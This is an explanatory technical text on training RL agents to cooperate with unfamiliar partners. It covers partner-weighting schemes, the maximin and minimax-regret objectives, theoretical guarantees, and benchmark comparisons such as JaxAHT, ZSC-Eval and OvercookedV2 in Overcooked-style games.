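Once the library is finished, the designer has to decide how often the agent practises with each partner, and different choices can produce different agents. Suppose a library for the weighted corner game contains one partner that always goes to A and one that always goes to C. The agent can't see its partner, and they play a single episode. If training uses the two partners equally often, going to A earns 8 points on average and going to C earns 7, so the agent learns to go to A. If training uses the C partner more than two thirds of the time, the agent learns to go to C.

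A designer can also aim to maximise the agent's return with its worst partner (*maximin utility*) or minimise its worst-case cooperative regret (*minimax regret*). Here both objectives lead to an agent that randomises.

| Training objective | Chance of going to A | Return with A partner | Return with C partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, partners equally often | 100% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
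| Minimax regret | 67% | 8.67 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| Maximin utility | 33% | 7.33 | 7.33 | 2.67 |
| Average, C partner 75% of the time | 0% | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The weights matter in this example because the agent can't tell its partners apart. If it could, the same policy would be optimal for any weights, though the weights could still affect how quickly training finds it.

### Practising more with difficult partners

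Training with uniformly sampled partners tends to favour those with whom high scores are easy. In the form of training that Zhao and colleagues analyse, an episode's effect on the agent's policy scales with its return, so partners who allow high returns influence the agent most. The agent may then keep improving with them while neglecting the rest.

Zhao and colleagues first consider sampling each partner in proportion to one divided by the agent's current return with it. If the agent earns 200, 100 and 40 points with three partners, they get 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the practice. But a partner with whom the agent earns almost nothing would get nearly all of it. For stability, they use ranks instead:

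$$p_k=\frac{r_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,\beta}},$$

where $r_k$ is 1 for the partner with the highest return and $K$ for the one with the lowest. With $\beta=1$, the three partners get 17%, 33% and 50% of the practice. With $\beta=3$, they get 3%, 22% and 75%. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives uniform sampling, while a very large $\beta$ leaves only the hardest partner, which approximates maximin training.

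In the paper's Overcooked tests with a model of human play, the agent scored highest when training combined this sampling rule with the entropy bonus for partners. Removing either one lowered its score.

But a low return doesn't always mean that the agent has something to learn. If 40 points is the most anyone can earn with the third partner, at least half of the practice goes to a partner with whom the agent already plays perfectly. ROTATE's uniform sampling avoids a similar problem.

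### Choosing the weights as part of a game

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let the weights respond to the agent during training. If $w_k$ is the probability of practising with partner $k$, their two games are

$$\max_\pi\min_w\sum_k w_k\,J(\pi,\sigma_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_w\sum_k w_k\big[J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma_k),\sigma_k)-J(\pi,\sigma_k)\big].$$

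The maximin utility game shifts weight towards partners with whom the agent earns little, while the minimax regret game shifts it towards partners with whom the agent could earn much more than it does. ROTATE's game has the same form as the regret game, but ROTATE searches for new partners, while the other two games only reweight a fixed library. Villin and colleagues also include episodes in which the agent plays with copies of itself.

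If the library and the underlying game are finite, both games have a solution. The agent can be treated as choosing a random mixture of deterministic policies, so its expected return is linear in that mixture and in the weights. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, and the game's value is the same whether the agent or the weights are chosen first. An agent that solves the maximin game earns at least that game's value, on average, under any mix of partners from the library.

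Finding the worst weights and then training an ordinary best response to them isn't enough. In the corner example, the worst weights are one third for the A partner and two thirds for the C partner. With those weights fixed, going to A and going to C both earn 7.33 on average, so the agent might learn to always go to A and earn only 6 with the C partner. The weights have to keep changing so that any such habit lowers the agent's average score.

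Villin and colleagues do this with *gradient descent-ascent*, which starts from equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the agent's return with every partner and, for the regret game, its regret.
2. Shift the weights towards low returns or high regrets, then adjust them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
3. Update the agent's policy to raise its return under the current weights.

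The policy update is the same in both games, because the best-response returns don't depend on the agent. When training ends, the algorithm randomly picks one of the policies from training, because the policy and the weights can circle around a solution without settling on it. The convergence proof covers a simple class of policies playing with fixed partners, but not the neural networks used in larger games.

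Take the three partners with returns of 200, 100 and 40, and suppose that the best possible returns are 260, 200 and 40. The regrets are then 60, 100 and 0. With a step size of 0.001, one update changes the weights as follows:

| Best possible return | Agent's return | Weight before | After, maximin utility | After, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 200 | 33.3% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 38.0% |
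| 40 | 40 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 28.0% |

The maximin game gives the agent more practice with the slow partner than the regret game does, although the agent can't improve with it. The difference is greater with a partner no agent can score with, such as a cook who blocks the only pot. The maximin game would eventually put all the weight on this cook, and the agent would stop learning because all its policies would score zero. The agent's regret with this cook is always zero, so the regret game moves the weight to other partners.

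The regret game requires an estimate of the best possible return with every partner, which takes extra training. To use the maximin game without these estimates, Villin and colleagues assume that for each partner at least two policies earn different returns. This assumption rules out the cook who blocks the pot, with whom every policy earns the same return, but it still allows the slow partner. An agent that earns 40 points with the slow partner and at least 40 with everyone else has solved the maximin game, even if it could earn 260 with the others.

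### A three-round Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method in a game small enough to compute exactly. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in three rounds. Each player earns 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The players don't share a reward, so the game tests the weighting of partners more than teamwork.

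The library had nine hand-written partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move. For testing, Villin and colleagues generated 512 random variations on these partners. "Uniform" in the table is ordinary best-response training with equal weights.

| Method | Training: average | Training: worst | Training: largest regret | Test: average | Test: worst | Test: largest regret |
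|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | **3.00** | 9.00 | **8.34** | **3.00** | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | **3.79** | 7.96 | 2.78 | **4.35** |
| Uniform | **8.54** | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

In training, each of the first three methods did best on the measure it optimises. Compared with uniform training, the maximin agent scored 0.85 points lower on average but 1 point higher with its worst partner.

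An agent can earn at most 3 points with a partner that always defects. The maximin game therefore put all its weight on this partner, and the agent learned to defect. Because it no longer practised with partners who cooperate, it never learned how to respond to cooperation.

The agent's largest regret is 9 points, which is what each of two copies loses by defecting throughout, since each earns 3 points and could have earned 12. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could keep the same worst case while lowering the largest regret and raising the average. The average can probably rise, but the largest regret can't fall if play between copies counts, because two copies of any agent with the same worst case will always defect against each other. To earn 3 points with the constant defector, such an agent must keep defecting for as long as its partner does.

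The maximin agent also had the highest average with the test partners. Its average rose from 7.69 in training to 8.34 in the test, but much of this rise may be because play between copies of the agent is one of ten cases in training and only one of 513 in the test. Without that case, its training average would have been about 8.2.

### Collaborative Cooking

The second experiment used Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. The game comes from Melting Pot, a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar players. The library had ten partners that differed in how much weight they gave to the other player's reward and to losses. Each agent trained for 40 million steps.

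The table averages the results over two kitchens. Villin and colleagues made the test partners the same way as the training partners, changing only the random seed. The Melting Pot partners come with the benchmark.

| Method | Training: average | Training: worst | Test: average | Test: worst | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
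| Minimax regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |
| Uniform | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Self-play | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 101.2 | 29.0 |
| Random actions | 42.8 | 0 | 32.2 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |

The maximin agent came first in every column. But its worst return fell by 71% from the training partners to the test partners, which differed only in seed, compared with 65% for uniform training. Its average return fell by about as much as uniform training's. The Melting Pot partners were probably easier to work with, since random actions earned almost twice as much with them.

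Uniform training should have had the highest average on the training partners, because it maximises that average. Its average was 57 points below the maximin agent's, so it can't have come close to the optimum. In one kitchen, it still earned almost nothing in at least one of its training pairings. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights act like a curriculum and speed up learning. The gap may therefore reflect how fast the agents learn in 40 million steps more than any trade-off between the average and the worst case.

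Poor estimates of the best possible returns, which came from 10 million steps of training per partner, probably hurt the regret agent's performance. The agent's maximum regret on the test partners was still the lowest, at 248 points compared with 266 for the maximin agent, but this difference is within the uncertainty of the runs.

Each method had only three training runs, all with the same training library and test partners. The reported uncertainty therefore doesn't include how much the results would vary if the two seeds had produced different partners.

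### Partners close to the library

Solving either game guarantees nothing about a stranger unless the stranger resembles someone in the library. Villin and colleagues measure resemblance by comparing action probabilities. For a single partner, the distance is

$$d(\sigma,\sigma')=\max_h\sum_b\big|\sigma(b\mid h)-\sigma'(b\mid h)\big|,$$

the largest total difference after any history $h$. It ranges from 0 to 2. If one partner steps left 80% of the time and otherwise right, and another steps left 60% of the time, their distance is 0.4.

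Suppose a stranger is within distance $\varepsilon$ of a library member. We can imagine the two partners making their random choices together, so that they act differently at any given step with a probability of at most $\varepsilon/2$. Until they do, the agent sees the same history with both and earns the same rewards. If they first differ at step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps, then $T-t+1$ rewards are still at stake. Let $\lVert\rho\rVert$ be the largest reward in a single step. If no reward is negative, the two returns differ by at most

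$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(T-t+1)\lVert\rho\rVert=\frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)\lVert\rho\rVert}{4}\le\frac{\varepsilon T^2\lVert\rho\rVert}{2}.$$

The last expression is Villin and colleagues' bound. If rewards can be negative, this argument allows twice as much, slightly more than their formula gives.

When every possible stranger is within $\varepsilon$ of some library member, the maximin agent's worst return with strangers is therefore at most $\varepsilon T^2\lVert\rho\rVert/2$ below its worst return in the library. The bound for regret is twice as large because the best possible return can change too. The average return has no such guarantee, because all the strangers could resemble the agent's worst training partner, and its average would then fall to about its worst return in the library.

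The bound says nothing useful about the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The test partners were within $\varepsilon=0.5$ of the library, the game has three rounds and the largest reward is 5, so the allowance is

$$\frac{0.5\times3^2\times5}{2}=11.25.$$

The guaranteed return in the library is only 3, so the bound is below zero, and no return in this game can be negative. The bound would become informative only with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.13. The tighter sum in the derivation gives an allowance of 7.5, which is still too large. A much simpler argument gives a better guarantee. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 point per round with any partner, so it is guaranteed at least 3 points without a library.

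The bound weakens with the square of episode length because a longer episode gives the stranger more chances to act differently and leaves more reward to lose after each deviation. In an Overcooked episode of 400 steps, with up to 20 points per step, limiting the loss to one soup would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.0000125.

This is partly because the formula allows for a delivery at every step, which is impossible in any kitchen. If a team can earn at most $G$ points in total, the same argument limits the loss to $\varepsilon TG/2$. With $G=400$, $\varepsilon$ could be as large as 0.00025, but the stranger could still depart from the library member's behaviour only about once in 20 episodes.

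Like the bonuses for acting differently, the distance compares what partners do, not what response they need, so two partners who take different routes to corner A can be at distance 2, the maximum. Any two different partners that never randomise are at this distance. In a game with 50 situations and two actions in each, a library would have to contain all $2^{50}$ such partners, about $10^{15}$, for each of them to be close to a member. The guarantee therefore mainly covers slightly altered copies of partners the agent has already trained with.

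### A target class and a safe minimum

For other strangers, an agent can aim to play well with a specified class of partners and avoid disaster with everyone else. Powers and Shoham set out an early version of this requirement in *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (2005). Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate*, apply it to two players who repeat a one-step game and share the payoff. They ask for two things:

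- *Targeted optimality*: with any partner in the target class, the agent's average payoff comes close to the best possible.
- *Safety*: with any other partner, the agent earns at least its *security value*, the highest average payoff it can guarantee alone.

The security value depends heavily on the game. In the weighted corner game with a hidden partner, the agent can guarantee an average of 5.33 points by going to A and B with probability 1/3 each and to C and D with probability 1/6 each. In plain Cooperative Reaching, it can guarantee an average of only a quarter of a point, by choosing a corner at random. In a kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, the guarantee is zero.

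The target class contains partners whose behaviour depends on features from a list the agent has in advance. One feature might be the partner's last action, and another whether the agent has played heads an even number of times so far. The next value of each feature must depend only on the current values and the actions the two players choose. The partner uses the first $K$ features on the list, and the agent doesn't know $K$.

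The agent builds one model of its partner for each possible value of $K$. It looks for the smallest model whose predictions agree, within sampling error, with those of all the larger ones. Once it has a model, working with the partner becomes a one-player planning problem. The agent also gives itself a bonus for reaching situations it has rarely seen, so it collects enough data to choose the right model.

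This takes many rounds. In *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (2013), Chakraborty and Stone analyse a similar algorithm for partners who remember only the last $K$ rounds. With two players and two actions each, there are $4^K$ possible memories, or about a thousand for $K=5$. The number of rounds in their guarantee also grows with $1/\varepsilon^7$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how close the agent must come to the best payoff. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by at least 128.

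These figures are worst cases, but the measured times were also long. In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010), Chakraborty and Stone tested an earlier version in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The other players defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. The agent needed about 16,000 rounds to play almost optimally, and about 30,000 when the others acted at random half the time. Such a guarantee has no practical benefit for an agent that meets a stranger for a single episode.

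The original version of the 2010 algorithm had a flaw in its safety guarantee. With a partner outside the target class, it could settle on a wrong model and keep earning less than its security value. Agents that update probabilities over wrong types can become falsely certain in the same way. The corrected version regularly checks its average payoff and, if the average is too low, plays its safe strategy until the average recovers. It doesn't need to identify which model is wrong, but it can lose a good deal before the check.

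The 2010 paper also excludes partners who punish a single mistake forever. The 2013 papers assume that a way of playing earns the same long-run average payoff wherever it starts, which has much the same effect.

### Partners who keep adapting

Chakraborty and Stone's guarantee of near-optimal play depends on the target class. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that without a target class, no algorithm can match even the best fixed action with every adaptive partner. The table lists what each result assumes.

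| | Chakraborty and Stone | Loftin and Oliehoek |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One-step game with a shared payoff, repeated many times | One-step game, repeated for ever |
| What the agent knows | The payoffs and a list of features the partner might use | The payoffs |
| Partner | Follows a fixed rule based on features from the list | Follows any rule, chosen to suit the agent's algorithm |
| Early mistakes | Do no lasting damage | Do no lasting damage |
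| Standard of comparison | The best policy with that partner | The best fixed action with that partner |
| Result | Close to the standard after enough rounds, and the security value with other partners | For every algorithm, some partner keeps it below the standard |

Loftin and Oliehoek's proof doesn't contradict the guarantees of earlier algorithms. Those algorithms assume that the agent can judge an action fairly by trying it for a bounded or slowly growing time. This isn't true of the partner in the proof, because there is no fixed limit on how long it can wait before responding.

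The size of the shortfall depends on how likely the agent's algorithm is to settle on one action. Let $g$ be the probability that it never does so in the matching game with $N$ actions when its partner plays at random. If the adaptive partner exploits whichever weakness costs the agent more, settling too early or never settling, the shortfall per round comes arbitrarily close to at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{N-2}{N}-g,\ \ g\,\frac{N-1}{N}\right\}.$$

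With ten actions, the bound is 0.8 for an algorithm that always settles and 0.9 for one that never does. Choosing at random whether to settle lowers the bound, but even the best choice, $g=0.42$, leaves it at about 0.38 out of a possible 1.

The theorem has a gap that could matter in practice. For an algorithm that may or may not settle, there may be no program that can work out how long the partner should wait. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable partner of this forgiving kind. For algorithms that are certain never to settle, a program can play the partner, so the problem remains even when partners must be computable.

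Games with changing states are harder still. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that limiting the other player's memory is not enough, even if that player has only a few possible policies. Learning becomes possible if the other player also always responds to a given agent policy in the same way. The simplest method then tries the agent's policies one by one, but its guarantee means little until there are more episodes than policies. On the five-by-five grid, the agent has about $10^{437}$ deterministic policies alone. These results allow for hostile players, and it is unclear how much easier the problem is with a partner who shares the agent's goal.

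Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming that partners adapt for a reason, such as following a complicated rule only if they expect it to earn more than a simple one. For example, a partner who is sure that the agent will always play action 1 has no reason to prepare a punishment for action 2. A designer could instead assume a limit on how many levels deep the partner reasons about what the agent will do.

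Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, show that a newcomer can be unable to cooperate fully even with sensible partners unless it has more information about them. In the group they consider, each member does nearly as well as its best fixed action in hindsight, whoever it plays with, and any two members cooperate efficiently. Members may have different payoffs, which they keep private. Such a group can still begin every game with an arbitrary code, like the handshakes in generated libraries, and cooperate fully only with players who answer correctly. A newcomer can't work out the code just by assuming that members are rational.

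Records of the group's members playing with one another make the problem easier. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose that the agent first imitate a member for long enough to learn what its partner wants, then commit to a fixed way of playing. A partner that learns from experience will adjust to it. Their guarantee needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, but imitating a member for the whole interaction could require exponentially more.

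## Results with unfamiliar artificial partners

How well an agent does with held-out partners depends partly on how closely they resemble its training partners. Researchers use four main kinds of artificial test partner, listed here roughly from most to least similar to a typical library: partners made with the library's own method but new random seeds, partners made with a different training method, programs that follow hand-written rules, and policies fitted to records of human play.

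This order is based on where partners come from and does not rank them by how hard they are to work with. In Collaborative Cooking, the maximin agent's worst return fell by 71% with test partners that differed from its training partners only in seed. Yet the original Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered almost as many soups with a model of human play as with new self-play partners.

### Four kinds of test partner

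The easiest test uses partners trained from new random seeds. A researcher can build a second library and use its members as test partners, or pair finished agents from separate runs. Finished agents can be less like the library partners than they seem, because a Fictitious Co-Play agent trains with self-play partners, not with other agents that have learned to adapt to their partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that Fictitious Co-Play agents often scored poorly even with copies of themselves, and suggested that these copies may be too unlike the partners in the library.

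Experimenters get partners from a different training method by running a rival algorithm. Wang and colleagues trained some of ROTATE's test partners with BRDiv and others with independent PPO (*IPPO*), in which two players train together, each learning with PPO. They varied the seeds and rewards of the IPPO partners, and removed candidates that added no variety to the cross-play results.

Hand-written partners can behave in ways that reward maximisation rarely produces. Some of *JaxAHT*'s foraging programs collect food in a fixed order, and others always pick the nearest or most valuable item. An "entitled" program does not approach an item until its teammate is standing beside it. In Overcooked, one program only loads pots, another only plates and delivers soup, and a third does everything. Such partners reveal failures that are not visible in average scores, as *PopGen*'s worst-partner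 scores showed. But they can also favour a particular library, since most of the scripts in the L-BRDiv tests used conventions that its libraries were meant to cover.

Partners based on human data are usually trained by *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to predict what a person would do next. *JaxAHT* uses this method in Overcooked. For foraging, it recorded 180 people, kept 1,299 games, and used reinforcement learning to train a partner that plays well while staying close to human behaviour.

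An agent's score with a human model can be misleading if the agent also trained with one. Liang and colleagues left such agents out of this test because the agents can exploit the model's habits in ways that wouldn't work with people.

### Held out, but not outside the library

A test partner can be absent from the library but still be of the same kind as the partners in it. Fictitious Co-Play's library consists of self-play partners, so test partners trained by self-play with new seeds are new samples from the same source.

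When Wang and colleagues broke down the ROTATE results by partner, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with IPPO partners, which they describe as "in-distribution" for its library. CoMeDi's high returns in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, the two kitchens where it came closest to ROTATE, also came largely from IPPO partners. ROTATE's gains were spread more evenly across the test partners.

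The mix of test partners can therefore determine which method scores higher. Suppose one agent has a normalised return of 0.9 with IPPO partners and 0.4 with scripted ones, while another gets 0.7 with both. If three quarters of the test partners come from IPPO, the first agent averages 0.775 and beats the second. If only half do, its average falls to 0.65 and the second agent scores higher.

### The JaxAHT benchmark

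*JaxAHT*, published in September 2026, contains the most carefully controlled comparison of library-building methods. It covers four two-stage methods (Fictitious Co-Play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi) and three that train the partners and the agent together (ROTATE, TrajeDi and COLE).

The five tasks are Level-Based Foraging on a 7-by-7 and a 12-by-12 grid, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi. The benchmark omits the kitchens Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination because different methods score almost the same in them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *ZSC-Eval* (2023). It omits full Hanabi because a self-play run typically takes about a billion steps.

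The researchers first tuned every method separately for every task. They tried up to 140 combinations of settings, except for Fictitious Co-Play, which had only 90. They kept the combination with the highest normalised return on a set of validation partners, none of which appeared in training or in the final test. A single method's scores varied widely with its settings, so a study that tuned its own method more carefully than its rivals could wrongly rank it first.

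They then trained each method with its chosen settings and five seeds. Every method had 195 million game steps per task, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. The two-stage methods spent 165 million of the 195 million steps on the library and the rest on the agent. The final test partners included hand-written programs, policies based on human data, and partners from IPPO, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi.

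No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. COLE was often the weakest. Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that researchers had developed many of the later methods to overcome the limitations of these two.

These results are more modest than the claims in earlier papers. In their original experiments, ROTATE ranked first on five of six tasks and COLE ranked first in four of five kitchens. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled the amount of training less strictly. This is plausible for the *PopGen* tests, in which the Fictitious Co-Play library came from only four training runs.

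The *JaxAHT* and ROTATE teams overlap. Caroline Wang, one of ROTATE's two lead authors, is also the corresponding author of *JaxAHT*. The overlap is less worrying because the benchmark presents ROTATE less favourably than the original paper did.

The choice of partners may have affected the ranking more. Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, two of the three strongest methods, met test partners made in much the same way as those in their own libraries. ROTATE did not have this advantage. BRDiv and L-BRDiv did, but they weren't among the leaders, so familiar partners alone don't guarantee a high score. The validation partners came only from IPPO, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi, so the tuning favoured settings that work with trained partners, even though the final test also included scripts and human models.

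The two-stage methods did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, while the methods that train partners and agent together did about equally well on both. *JaxAHT* takes this as a sign that building a complete library first scales less well to larger games. However, in its separate comparison of partner-modelling methods, agents trained on finished libraries from Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi did about equally well on both grids. Much of the drop may therefore come from BRDiv and L-BRDiv.

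### Choosing test partners by the response they need

A test set can contain many partners and still test few skills. If eight of ten partners need someone to load pots, an agent that can only load pots will get a high average score. *JaxAHT*'s cross-play results show some such overlap, especially among partners trained by the same method, where one partner's best response often works well with another.

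ZSC-Eval, a set of tools for testing agents with new partners, is designed to avoid such duplicates. It first trains many candidate partners. Each receives the game's reward plus private rewards or penalties for a few events, such as picking up a dish. Its teammate receives only the game's reward and serves as the candidate's estimated best response.

The selection then compares the best responses, not the candidates themselves. Let $\theta_i$ list how often each event happens when best response $i$ plays with its partner. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix $K$ with entries

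$$K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j.$$

For two partners, this is

$$\det K=(\theta_1\cdot\theta_1)(\theta_2\cdot\theta_2)-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

With both lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is $1-1=0$ if the two best responses do the same jobs in the same proportions, and $1-0=1$ if one handles only onions and the other only dishes. Adding a third partner whose best response is already in the set brings the determinant back to zero. ZSC-Eval repeatedly samples sets of the desired size and keeps the one with the largest determinant. It then adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

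To check whether this gives a better test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five methods by their scores with people in two kitchens, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking,

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical.

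| Kitchen and test partners | Hidden-Utility | Maximum Entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Human models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play partners | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
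| Human models | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play partners | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Results with self-play partners were the worst guide to results with people, particularly in Counter Circuit. Even the correlation of 0.10 there is inflated, because the self-play agent came last in every test. Among the other four methods, the correlation is −0.8. COLE came first with self-play partners and last of the four with people, while Hidden-Utility Self-Play did the reverse. This fits *JaxAHT*'s finding that COLE does best with IPPO partners.

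The evidence for ZSC-Eval is encouraging but limited to five methods and two kitchens. ZSC-Eval makes its partners by altering their rewards, as Hidden-Utility Self-Play does to build its library, so the benchmark could favour that method, just as IPPO partners favour Fictitious Co-Play. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked Hidden-Utility Self-Play one place higher than people did, but in Counter Circuit the two rankings matched.

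ZSC-Eval's summary score can also hide failures. ZSC-Eval normalises each return, then averages only the middle half of the scores. With eight partners, an agent that scores 0 with two and 0.8 with the other six gets 0.8, because the calculation drops the two lowest and two highest scores. A plain average would be 0.6. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting the spread, but the range they suggest as an example covers only the middle half too.

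They also split the test partners at the median of their self-play returns. Relative to the best possible score, all the methods did worse with the more skilled half, and larger libraries helped less there. They suggest this is because the libraries contain too few varied experts. Another possibility is that an agent can get close to the best score with a weak partner by doing most of the work itself, whereas a skilled partner leaves more to gain from good coordination.

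The same tools were also used in a football game where the agent joins two unfamiliar teammates. The self-play agent had a normalised return of 0.20, while five library methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with widely overlapping margins of error. In this game, training against a library mattered far more than the method used to build it.

### Best-response scores that are too low

*JaxAHT* estimated the best possible score with each test partner by training one PPO policy per partner for 10 million steps, pairing every policy with every test partner, and recording the highest return for each partner. The maximum could be calculated exactly only for some of the foraging scripts.

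Some agents in the benchmark still beat these estimated best scores. *JaxAHT* attributes this to skills that carry over between partners. An agent learning from scratch with a difficult partner may receive few rewards to learn from, while one that has trained with many partners already knows much of the task. The researchers therefore raised each partner's estimate to the highest return any policy had earned with that partner.

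This correction ensures that no agent in the comparison scores above 1, but the estimate may still be too low, and it depends on which agents were compared. If a future agent gets a higher return with a partner than the estimate, every other agent's normalised return with that partner falls. Normalised scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same partners and the same estimates.

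Poor estimates can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the best possible return is 100 with each of two partners, P and Q, but the experimenter estimates it at only 50 for Q:

| | Return with P | Return with Q | Average with wrong estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Agent Y | 65 | 50 | 0.825 | 0.575 |

The wrong estimate doubles the weight of every point earned with Q, which puts Y ahead of X. Estimates are most likely to be too low for partners that are hard to learn with, so these partners may get too much weight.

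### Unfamiliar states or unfamiliar conventions

An agent can fail with a stranger because the stranger follows a different convention or leads it into a situation it has never practised. Gessler and colleagues argue that unfamiliar situations explain most failures in the original Overcooked. They noticed that trained agents could get stuck even in Cramped Room when a person left plates on several counters, although the agents had every skill needed to make soup.

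A small game separates the two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button turns on an odd-numbered light bulb for one pet and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the pet, so he can always be right, whichever button Alice pressed. Self-play pairs still failed when they swapped members, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had practised with every bulb, and he scored perfectly with all ten self-play Alices without needing a new convention.

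To test the explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of players in each kitchen by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten pairs with different starting positions. At ten points during training, they had every combination of these players play together and saved every tenth state. Each episode then began from a randomly chosen saved state, but training continued by self-play, so players from different runs never learned together.

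| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

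Training from varied starts almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled cross-play returns in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Two other kitchens already had almost no gap. This is strong evidence that much of the trouble with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked comes from a lack of practice in unusual states. It also helps explain why a library of partners that simply move in different ways can be so useful.

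But about 60% of the gap remained in Coordination Ring and about 40% in Counter Circuit, so conventions may still matter there. The test was also easier than meeting a true stranger. All ten runs drew on the same pool of saved states, which came from games between the same players that were later paired in the test. A new player could lead them into states outside that pool, and training on shared states may have given the runs similar habits.

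Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where practice in more states should not be enough. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and cooks usually lose points for a wrong delivery. There are three types of kitchen, each with a smaller and a larger version:

- In *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can pay to show the recipe to the other cook, or try to signal it for free by placing items on counters.
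- In *Test-Time Protocol*, there is no such display, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code.
- In *Demo Cook*, the informed cook can reveal the recipe through the ingredients it puts in the pot.

The table gives average cross-play returns over ten runs.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
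| Grounded Coordination, small | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, large | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, small | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, large | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, small | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, large | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents typically earned 145 to 194 points with the partners they had trained with, and all four methods fell far short of that in most kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play did best in the first four kitchens, but its top score there was 46, less than a third of the 154 points that self-play agents earned in the same kitchen with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small library and think a larger one might help. They paired trained Fictitious Co-Play agents with one another, so the scores don't show how these agents would do with ordinary self-play partners. Varied starts helped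 most in the small Demo Cook kitchen, where a cook can infer the recipe from its partner's actions.

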